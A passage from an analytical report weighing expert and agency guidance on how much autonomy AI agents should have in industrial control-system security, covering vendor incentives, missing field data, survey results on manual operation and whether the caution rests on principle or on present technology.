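There are fewer independent judgements than documents, because some of the same agencies worked on several of them. The Australian-led guidance on agents came from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), as CyberMaterial notes, and all five had also taken part in the 2025 guidance for plants. Between the two, in January 2026, the NCSC led guidance on connections to OT, with CISA and the FBI among its partners, according to the security vendor Zentera.

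Vendors on both sides have commercial interests. Darktrace earns money from autonomy, while Sophos has a reason to value human investigators because it runs detection and response services for more than 60,000 customers. OPSWAT, whose employee Tran argued against autonomous changes in plants, also helped present the SANS survey, according to the SANS Institute (2026). These vendors may still be right, but a vendor's view is more persuasive when it could hurt sales of its own product. Honeywell promotes autonomous control rooms, yet it also says that AI which acts will need clear decision rights, human oversight and tests of how a wrong response would affect operations, as Trend reports. Customers may prefer a cautious supplier, however, so saying this may not hurt Honeywell's sales.

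The largest weakness is that nobody seems to have published data from working plants on how often AI agents block the wrong connection, or how often an approval step catches a bad recommendation. The experts agree on a reasonable precaution, but not on the basis of measured results.

Their advice also assumes that people can take over. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes another SANS survey, in which every security chief who answered expected the plant to keep running if its IT systems were fully compromised. Only 15% of the 696 practitioners said they could keep critical processes running safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. The group of security chiefs was smaller, so the contrast is only suggestive. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a third of respondents were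 using AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. Owners may therefore give agents more authority because they are short of people, even if the evidence for the agents doesn't improve.

### Principle or present technology

Some of the opposition is based on principle. Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* (2026) argues that AI can't accept legal, regulatory or ethical responsibility for what it does, however capable it becomes. Its example is the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was probably false. The article is about AI in organisations generally, and nuclear retaliation is about the worst and least reversible response imaginable. This makes the example a good argument for human judgement before a catastrophic action, but it has little bearing on a ten-minute block.

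Most of the caution depends on the present state of the technology. The agencies call their limits provisional, and Atos says autonomy must be earned. Dan Petrillo of the security firm BlueVoyant calls complete autonomy the wrong goal, but he also complains that the AI is "still maturing." His argument, which Rowe reports in *AI in the SOC*, is about office security. Lindfors expects owners to loosen the limits as they see the AI working. He thinks AI could next simulate a change before making it, and later monitor the results so that another AI could reverse a mistake.

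If that works, experts could accept autonomous changes to a network fairly soon. The agreement about physical actions will probably last longer, because their effects are harder to undo.
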